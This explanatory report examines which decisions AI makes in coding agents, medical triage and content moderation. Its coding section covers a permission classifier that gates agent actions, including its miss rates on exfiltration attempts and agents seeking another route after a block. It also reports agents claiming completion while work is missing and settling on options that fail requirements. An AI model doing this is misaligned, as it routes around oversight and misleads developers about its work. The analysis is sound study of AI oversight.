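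### When a model gives permission

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscriptions, though large corporate customers still had to switch it on. The previous default required developers to approve actions themselves. In auto mode, a model decides whether an action is authorised, so developers delegate the decision to let a command run.

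Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which of the agent's actions are checked before they run. The agent can always read and search files. It can also edit files in the project folder without a check, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier built on a language model. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for and with more than twenty default rules against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off logging. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

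Under this arrangement, the model decides whether each command is acceptable, but people still influence that decision through instructions and rules. The user's instructions count as evidence of what the user has authorised, so a vague request now affects permissions as well as design. Anthropic wrote the default rules on which kinds of command are acceptable, and customers can add to them.

When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic published these error rates:

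| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from sessions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

The 0.4% partly fills a gap in the experiment with 1,053 testers, which did not report how often the classifier stopped safe commands. The 17% miss rate matters most for everyday work, where an agent that is trying to help can do more than anyone agreed to. It comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks are harder than ordinary work, so the 7% does not replace the earlier figures.

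Even with a false alarm rate of only 0.4%, most of the classifier's blocks may be mistakes. If one action in a thousand goes beyond what the user authorised, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 unauthorised ones and about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its blocks would be wrong. This is more tolerable than it sounds, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a wrong block, whereas a deletion that the classifier misses may be permanent.

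In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) without meaning that it may overwrite the project's shared history. The difficult part of permission is therefore working out what the user meant, as in the first decision in the shop example. A check that only detected dangerous commands would not solve this problem.

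Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. Simon Willison, one of the four programmers whom Ververs and colleagues studied, accepted on his blog that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the results. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. Nobody then has to decide whether to approve each action, but the agents cannot do work that needs such access.

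### Reviewing the code but not the actions

If a developer gives permissions freely because they intend to read all the code before merging it, their review will come too late to prevent many kinds of harm. An agent that reads a file of passwords, or deletes data while testing a change, may leave no trace in the code.

Of the 203 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

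Respondents only had to habitually approve at least one of the seven kinds of action without a close look to be counted, and doing so can be sensible when the action is familiar. For each kind, only a minority did this, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. More worryingly, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve something without a close look (70%) than those who did not (43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavier use might otherwise have explained it, since it brings both more requests and more news of incidents.

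Developers who inspected *diffs*, line-by-line displays of changes to the code, less often approved four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, unlike a bare command, but these developers may also just be more careful.

All of this is self-reported, and the survey had no question about rules that let commands run without an approval request. A developer with a broad rule might honestly report approving very little without review, even if many commands run unreviewed.

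### Finished, merged and released

Developers let an agent decide what is good enough when they accept its report that it has finished without checking the work against the requirements. In the same survey, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim completion while parts were missing or broken. Some of this may be plain error, but *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes something closer to a choice, in which an agent considers an option that meets a requirement, then commits to one that does not and accepts it as good enough. In one example, the agent first considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed, which was correct. It then added a preference that the task did not state and settled on a different option before writing any code.

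A person still performs almost every merge, at least formally. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructs the histories of 29,585 pull requests made with five AI coding tools, nearly all from the middle of 2025. Automated accounts carried out only 54 of the merges, or 0.24%, and a person had reviewed the change first in 33 of those. The remaining 21 may reflect settings that people chose, such as merging automatically once the tests pass. The logs record which account executed a merge, but not who decided to merge.

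The person who merges a pull request may not have reviewed it closely. In the same data, 76.5% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools reached an outcome without a recorded review, while 90.3% of those made with GitHub's Copilot agent had one. Part of this difference comes from the projects' own rules. A recorded review is also weak evidence of careful reading, because a thirty-second glance and a thorough review look the same in the logs.

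In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand a sample of 364 merged pull requests, all of which had comments from a person. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or corrected the code. Reviewers had intervened in 15.4%, often over missing tests or a project's conventions. As with approval rates, a merge without corrections could come from an inattentive reviewer or from an attentive one who had nothing to correct.

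Agents now do much of the reviewing too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, 57.6% were reviewed only by agents and 8.1% only by people. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where AI both writes and reviews a change, but they caution that a person may also have reviewed it. A developer who merges whatever an AI reviewer has passed is in a similar position to the German bank advisor with a green light. Only an influence experiment could show how often developers do this.

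Records of pull requests end at the merge, so they don't show who decides to deploy. Where a project releases every merged change automatically, the person who merges a change also decides to deploy it. Developers seem to want a say in deployment. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code.

### Does it depend on the decision or on the developer?

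Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers give agents depends little on the activity, which suggests that developers don't delegate mainly according to what is at stake. They asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. More developers gave high ratings to testing (53%) than to planning (34%), but some supervised testing closely and others let the agent plan alone.

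A list of the decisions Claude Code can make would be the same for every customer, although one developer delegates nearly all of them and another hardly any. This variation counts against describing a coding agent by the decisions it can make. Knowing which developer is using the agent would be more informative than knowing whether the task is testing or documentation.

The finding is weaker than it looks because the survey measured activities, and an activity such as testing contains several decisions, including what to test, how to write the test, and whether a failure matters. When Anthropic's model classified individual decisions, the user's share was 70% for one type and 20% for the other. Some of the variation between developers may also come from how they use a five-point scale, since one person's 3 can be another's 4. The 70.3% of the variation that fits neither explanation includes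 measurement error and any tendency of individual developers to treat some activities differently from others.

Merge records suggest that the kind of change does affect whether projects review agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, the share of agent-written changes without review was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For changes written by people, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. The projects seem to sort agents' work by how risky they think it is. This would be expected if whole teams decide what to merge, while each developer sets permissions by habit.

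Variation between developers is also a problem for autonomy scales, because a level assigned to a product will be wrong for many of its users. Wu and colleagues originally planned to use the five user roles from operator to observer, but people who tried out the survey found them difficult and slow to interpret. A description of what is delegated, whether by decision or by autonomy level, has to include the settings. For example, "Claude Code in auto mode, in a project where a named engineer merges and every merge goes live" identifies at least two delegated decisions, the permission to run commands and the automatic release, while "Claude Code" alone identifies none. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions may go ahead freely, which need approval and who checks the effects, so that these settings no longer depend on who is working.

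## Which decisions does AI make in medical triage?

Triage means deciding which patients a clinician sees, which clinician sees them and how soon. An emergency nurse does this by working out who in the waiting room can safely wait. When people say that AI does triage, they can mean at least four different decisions:

| Decision | Example | If the software underestimates a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
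| Ordering a queue | Moving a brain scan to the top of a radiologist's list | A radiologist reads the scan, but later |
| Choosing how many readers a scan gets | Sending a mammogram to one radiologist instead of two | One radiologist reads the scan, with no colleague to catch a miss |
| Telling a patient how urgently to seek care | Advising an appointment this week instead of an ambulance | No clinician hears about the patient unless the patient ignores the advice |
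| Closing a case without a clinician | Renewing a prescription automatically | The patient gets the wrong treatment and nobody has looked |

The chance that a clinician will notice a mistake falls sharply from the top of the table to the bottom. An autonomy scale could still put all four decisions at the same level, because software can make any of them without human approval.

### Moving a scan up the queue

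The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts software for medical images largely by how clinicians are meant to use its output. Section 892.2080 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers radiology triage software, which analyses scans and alerts clinicians to the urgent ones. This software may not point to a specific place in the original image or remove a scan from the reading queue, and the standard of care must remain the default for every patient. Section 892.2070 covers software that marks possible abnormalities for the clinician reading the scan, and it excludes triage. Section 892.2090 covers software that also characterises what it finds, to inform the diagnosis. All three categories are in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes.

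A company could sell the same bleeding detector under different headings, depending on whether it alerts a doctor to the scan or draws a circle around the bleed. These headings come close to classifying software by the decision it makes, which an autonomy rating would not do.

The triage category is based on the assumption that a radiologist will read every scan anyway, so a patient whose scan gets no alert should be no worse off than before. That depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. Suppose the hospital reads flagged scans first, each scan takes ten minutes to read, and a patient with a bleed is sixth in line. Without the software, this patient waits 50 minutes. If the software flags the scan, a radiologist reads it at once. If the software misses the bleed and flags three scans further back, those three go first and the patient waits 80 minutes.

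For this patient, the software has made a decision that could be hard to undo, even though it seems to fit its category because the scan is still in the queue and a radiologist still reads it. A hospital can avoid the extra delay by sending the alerts to a second doctor while the radiologist reads the scans in their original order. A missed bleed then waits 50 minutes, as it would have without the software. The software's category is the same in both hospitals, so an inspector would have to ask what happens to the scans that get no alert.

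### One reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

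In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests.

At least one radiologist read every scan, and the AI's score determined whether a second would read it too. The AI did not decide whether a woman had cancer or whether she should come back.

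| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancers* are those that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. In the AI group it is 6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55, or 80.5%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. In both groups, about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women had a false alarm. The detection rates and the 44.2% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

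The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, with "much worse" defined beforehand as a rate more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly met the trial's standard, but because the interval includes higher rates, the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

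The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening (1.4 more per 1,000 women) and only slightly from fewer interval cancers (0.2 fewer per 1,000). Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the additional cancers would probably otherwise have stayed undetected until at least the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused any trouble. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is somewhat reassuring because confined cancers are more often harmless.

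### What produced the gain?

In MASAI, the AI marked suspicious areas and chose the number of readers. It did both for every woman in the AI group, so the trial can't show how much each role contributed to the extra cancers found.

The choice of how many radiologists read each scan accounts for nearly all of the measured reduction in workload. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist. If the other 10% got two readings, the average is 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2. That is a 45% reduction, which almost exactly matches the measured one.

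That choice is much less likely to explain the extra cancers found, because removing the second radiologist from nine scans in ten should, if anything, lead to more misses. The marks are the more obvious explanation, and a Korean study called AI-STREAM provides some support for it. Korea's screening programme uses one radiologist per scan, so there was no second reader to remove, and detection was 13.8% higher with the AI's help. But AI-STREAM was not randomised, and the sorting could also have helped in MASAI. Radiologists who know that a scan is in the riskiest tenth may search it more carefully, and those with half as many scans to read may be less tired.

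A trial with four groups could separate the effects of the AI's two roles, which are showing radiologists its marks and deciding which mammograms get a second reading. One group would use neither, one only the marks, one only the decision about second readings, and one both. Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital cannot rely on MASAI's results if it wants to use the score to reduce second readings without showing radiologists the marks.

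Other trials gave AI different decisions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a meeting where radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could add cases to the discussion but could not reduce the number of radiologists reading each scan. The review of ten years of research calculates an average effect across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

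MASAI's program would not be triage software under the FDA's definition, because it marked places on the image and removed a reading that the mammogram would otherwise have had. Gommers and colleagues nevertheless write that it was used "to triage examinations". The sorting has no direct equivalent in most US screening, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

The cut-off between 9 and 10 also needs maintenance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites ran Google's mammography program alongside normal screening, the live scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold had to be recalibrated. If something similar happened in a system like MASAI's and scores drifted downwards, fewer women would get a second reader. An individual radiologist would be unlikely to notice, because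 each scan would look like any other scan that needed only one reading.

### Telling a patient how urgently to seek care

A consumer chatbot can make a triage decision before the patient contacts a hospital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, *Nature Medicine* published a test of the chatbot's advice, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues.

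Clinicians wrote 60 descriptions of patients, covering 21 areas of medicine. The researchers gave a chatbot 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and gender and whether the symptoms were played down, and collected 960 responses. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, three physicians independently assigned each case to one of four levels (non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency), and the researchers compared the chatbot's advice with theirs.

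The chatbot did well on the two middle levels. But it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians did. Some of these patients had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, or were close to respiratory failure, and the chatbot sometimes advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in such cases. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. Over-triage wastes time and money, while under-triage could kill someone, so a single accuracy score for all 960 responses would be of little use.

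The 52% depends on which descriptions were tested, and should not be read as the chance that a real emergency patient will get bad advice. Each description counts 16 times, so a few difficult ones can move the figure a long way. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the chatbot correctly recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. A test with more strokes would therefore have produced a lower rate. The result also applies only to the product as it was in early 2026.

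Playing down the symptoms made the advice more likely to shift towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If the chance of such a shift were otherwise 10%, this would raise it to about 57%. People often play down their symptoms, or have relatives who do it for them, but a nurse in the same room could still see that the patient was struggling to breathe.

In some cases the chatbot gave the wrong advice despite a correct analysis. Digital Health Insights describes a patient with symptoms of early respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health explained the danger, then advised the patient to wait. That answer might have scored well on a test of medical knowledge because it recognised the illness. The error only shows up if someone grades the decision the patient has to act on, which is whether to go to hospital now.

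A patient who asks an AI system whether to seek emergency care may effectively be delegating that decision. They can still call an ambulance whatever the system advises, but they are asking because they don't know how serious their symptoms are, and no clinician is there to disagree. If they follow advice to stay at home, there may be no medical record that anyone made a decision. A company that counted only complaints could miss most of these cases.

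Ramaswamy and colleagues used fictional patients, so they measured the advice but not its influence. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study of older models with members of the public. Participants who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital physician, argues that the decisive test for such tools is how they perform in real triage, where human clinicians currently do better.

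### Renew, or pass to a doctor

Utah is preparing to let AI renew some prescriptions without a clinician. In January 2026, the state waived its usual rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI this way. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a patient confirms their identity online and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history, while the program checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. The program then renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service.

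The program decides whether to renew a prescription or pass the request to a doctor. It can renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it is not allowed to start a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. It also cannot refuse a request, so its two possible mistakes are renewing a drug the patient should no longer take and sending a routine request to a doctor.

People made an important part of the decision in advance when they wrote the list of drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list has about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Outside clinicians had some riskier drugs removed before the launch.

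Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards still raised concerns about several drugs on the remaining list, and in May the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and be sent to a doctor if any answer was worrying. It wanted patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, to have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal. The list supposedly excludes drugs that need routine monitoring, so the chlorthalidone proposal suggests that the boundary of the delegated decision was less clear than the list made it look.

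### Who reviews the renewals

The pilot has three phases, and the doctor's role changes in each. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets them out in a letter to the state's medical licensing board:

| Phase | What a doctor reviews | The doctor's power over the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval gate |
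| Two | Renewals, soon after the program issues them | A veto, if the review comes early enough |
| Three | A random sample | None over most renewals |

In phase two, the doctor's veto weakens gradually as the review gets later. A doctor who finds a mistake an hour after the renewal can probably still stop the patient from collecting the pills. After a week, the doctor can stop only the rest of the course, which is still most of a 90-day renewal.

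Accounts differ on how many renewals doctors will check in phase two. The state's letter says that clinician review "is required", which suggests all of them, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample, which would leave 90% unreviewed. Accounts also differ on when phase one ends. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says that physicians will review the first 250 patients, while Medical Economics (2026) gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which could take far longer to reach.

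Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. ABC News had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, and headlines about AI prescribing without doctors described that plan. In phase one, a doctor must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, so the program has not formally taken over the decision to renew.

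### Did the doctors agree?

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests.

News reports have given the doctors' agreement with the recommended renewals as either 91% or 97%. Both figures come from the state's data sheet, but they measure different things. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and the case went to a second doctor. The 97% is the share in which at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out roughly like this:

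| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| Passed to a doctor | Doctor agreed that this was right | 193 |
| Passed to a doctor | Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

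The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The 97% includes a second doctor's review of the cases where the first disagreed with the AI, but no second doctor seems to have checked the 655 renewals that the first approved, and some of those would presumably have drawn objections too. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's undated slides for the licensing board, officials say that the reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat any single doctor's view as the right answer.

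Doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so the 91% agreement doesn't measure how often the AI detects problems. The state's memorandum lists what a pharmacy record can leave out, including recent blood tests, newly diagnosed kidney disease and pregnancy. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the known disagreements ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is encouraging for a small pilot, but doctors were approving every renewal at the time, so it shows little about what would happen without them.

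To address the missing information, the memorandum recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their medical records or offer them a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. A strict requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

### How hard is a renewal?

The American College of Physicians opposes letting AI approve prescription renewals without a physician's review at the time. It argues that when a patient requests more pills, a doctor may discover that the patient is getting worse or reacting badly to a drug. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension, but the state refused.

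Utah's officials compare the program with current practice, in which renewals are often not reviewed very carefully. In ordinary clinics, a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record alone. The memorandum also cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths each year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed, so delaying a renewal has risks too. But it concedes that a patient's full history is most useful for long-term conditions, which are the conditions the pilot covers.

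This comparison makes the 87 overly cautious referrals harder to dismiss. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did, some of the 87 patients would get their pills sooner, but some of the 193 whom the AI rightly passed to a doctor might get renewals they should not have. That adjustment could affect more patients than any single renewal, and in phase three most of them would never reach a doctor who could notice. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

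Whether federal device rules apply to Doctronic's AI is also disputed. The company's executives regard it as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts told ABC News that it has crossed into the FDA's jurisdiction. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The FDA's categories for triage and diagnostic imaging software do not settle this, because they cover the analysis of scans.

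*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three more health pilots, which Utah approved in October, could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. One of them, Nolla Health's, lets AI write first prescriptions for acne. It also has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), so its planned path to autonomy resembles Doctronic's. But a first prescription requires judging what the patient has and which drug to try, while a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen for that patient.

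## Which decisions are automated in content moderation?

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules about what its users may post. The largest social networks carry far more posts than people could read, so software checks nearly everything and passes a small selection to human reviewers. At least six decisions affect what becomes of a post:

| Decision point | Example | What happens if no person acts |
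|---|---|---|
| Where to set the thresholds | How sure must the software be before it removes a video? | The current setting stays in force |
| What to flag | Does this video look like a scam? | The software flags it or ignores it |
| What to remove at once | Should the video disappear before anyone has checked it? | The software removes it if its score is high enough |
| What to show less | Should the video stay up but reach fewer people? | The software restricts it or does not |
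| What to send to a reviewer, and in which order | Does a report of a death threat go ahead of a report of spam? | The post stays up until its turn comes, which may be never |
| How to rule on an appeal | Should the video come back? | The earlier outcome stands, or software rules on the appeal |

Both users and software flag posts. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) explain in *Trading nuance for scale?* that software does this by matching or by prediction. *Matching* compares a post with a collection of known material, and platforms use it mainly for terrorist and copyrighted content. *Prediction* estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. Platforms need prediction for most hate speech, and a human reviewer may also be involved.

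Besides removing a post, a platform can demote it, restrict it by age, label it, stop people from interacting with it, cut off its author's payments or close their account. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical documentation for a public database of moderation decisions, lists these alternatives.

### A million posts

Some invented figures show how much of this work software can settle. Out of 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 break the rules. The software gives every post a score, removes those with the highest scores, sends those in the middle to reviewers and leaves the rest up:

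| What the software does | Posts | Posts that break the rules | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the post at once | 5,000 | 4,750 | Nothing |
| Sends the post to a reviewer | 20,000 | 3,250 | Remove 3,500, of which 3,000 break the rules |
| Leaves the post up | 975,000 | 2,000 | Nothing |

The software alone decides what happens to 980,000 posts, or 98% of the total, and people look at the other 20,000. The platform removes 8,500 posts, 5,000 of them by software alone. The company could truthfully announce that 59% of its removals are automated, but this would wrongly suggest that people and software share the work fairly evenly.

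Nearly all of these are posts that the software leaves up. Leaving a post up is as much a decision as removing it, because the post could have been removed and the software's output stands unless a person steps in. Of the 2,250 rule-breaking posts that stay online, the software left up 2,000 without review, and reviewers wrongly cleared the other 250.

One could object that 98% exaggerates the software's role. Of the 975,000 posts it leaves up, 973,000 break no rule, and most of them are presumably things like holiday photographs that nobody would have considered removing. Calling each of these a consequential decision stretches the term. The software's share depends heavily on which cases one counts:

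| Cases counted | Settled by software alone | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 5,000 of 8,500 | 59% |
| Posts that break the rules | 6,750 of 10,000 | 68% |
| Wrong outcomes | 2,250 of 3,000 | 75% |
| All posts | 980,000 of 1,000,000 | 98% |

The wrong outcomes are the 750 harmless posts that are removed and the 2,250 rule-breaking posts that stay up. The two middle rows probably best summarize how much depends on the software. A company can calculate those rows only if it knows how many violations it has left up, and it can't learn that from its removals.

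The share of removals that are automated can fall to zero with little change in how many posts the software decides. If the company also sent the 5,000 highest-scoring posts to reviewers, people would make every removal, but the software alone would still decide 97.5% of posts.

### A report that nobody read

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to make an offensive remark about refugees. The councillor and another person reported it to Meta. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, Meta's systems did not prioritise the post for human review, so it stayed up. Both appealed, and again no person reviewed the post.

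The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds, can overrule the company on individual posts. One of the two people took the case there, and in September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. By then the video and the album it belonged to had more than 5,000 views.

Meta's systems had effectively decided that nobody would look at the reports or, later, the appeals. A count of automated removals would include neither decision.

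Human review might not have changed the outcome. When the Board brought the case to Meta's attention, the company concluded that the video broke no rule and did not need an AI label. A minority of the Board's members also thought it was not hate speech. The software may therefore have had little influence on whether the video stayed up, but it determined whether anyone at Meta considered the councillor's complaint. The same was true of the program that screened job applications.

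The Oversight Board is asking Meta to move AI-made content up the review queue when users report it, according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. Unless Meta also adds reviewers, other reports will wait longer or go unread.

### The EU's public database

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, requires a platform to give users a *statement of reasons* whenever it restricts their content for being illegal or breaking its terms. Platforms must also send these statements to a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. In each statement, the platform reports whether it detected the content automatically and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

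Separating the two fields improves on a single autonomy rating because it lets the database distinguish a post that software found and a reviewer removed from one that a user reported and software removed.

The company in the example would file 8,500 statements. For the 5,000 posts that the software removed, it would report automatic detection and a fully automated decision. It could describe the reviewers' 3,500 removals as "not automated", because a person made the final decision, or as "partly automated", because software chose which posts the person saw. It would file nothing about the 991,500 posts that stayed up, because platforms must file a statement only when they restrict something, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The database also leaves out the posts, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether a removal was right.

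Some decisions to show a post to fewer people are missing too. A platform has to file a statement when it demotes a post for breaking its terms, but not when its ranking software shows the post to hardly anyone because it predicts that people will find it dull. The author may end up with just as few readers in both cases.

In September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. This percentage is not much use for understanding social networks because, according to a blog post by Maynard, Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost entirely about product listings.

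Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, provide better figures. They collected all 630 million statements that the eight largest social networks in the EU filed for the second half of 2025. They then compared these with the summary reports that the same companies must publish under the same law. Five of the networks illustrate how far the answers differ:

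| Platform | Statements | Automation according to the database | The company's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | No decision fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| Instagram | 53 million | No decision fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | A broadly similar share |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partly automated, after detection without automation | Very high levels of full automation |
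| X | 0.2 million | Almost no automation | 20.9 million actions on its own initiative |

Facebook's own report contradicts the impression the database alone might give, that TikTok has automated its removals while Facebook keeps a person involved in every one. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the first 100 days, and *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) had already found mismatches of this kind.

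X files statements only about illegal content, so the database contains almost none of its moderation. X also says it made nearly all of these decisions without automation and on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. YouTube said in its report that it took about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but the database contains only about 170,000 of them.

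Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell from the data which version is correct or why the versions differ. They think companies may interpret "fully", "partly" and "not automated" in different ways. Suppose a reviewer removes one image and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. One company might call those removals fully automated, while another might call them partly automated because a person judged the original. Something like this could explain Pinterest's figures, though this is a guess. Its decisions came a median of 372 days after users posted the content, which would fit a search for old copies.

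These mismatches count against the thesis that systems are best described by their decisions, because some companies described their own pipelines twice and gave different answers. Trujillo and colleagues recommend more explicit definitions, which might fix much of the problem, but the Commission had already standardised the reports for this period and that didn't prevent the mismatches.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

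The DSA reports also include measures of how well the automated systems perform. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. *Accuracy* is the share of all posts that the system classifies correctly. *Precision* is the share of the posts it acts on that break the rules. *Recall*, called sensitivity in cancer screening, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system detects, so Facebook's system misses nearly half of them.

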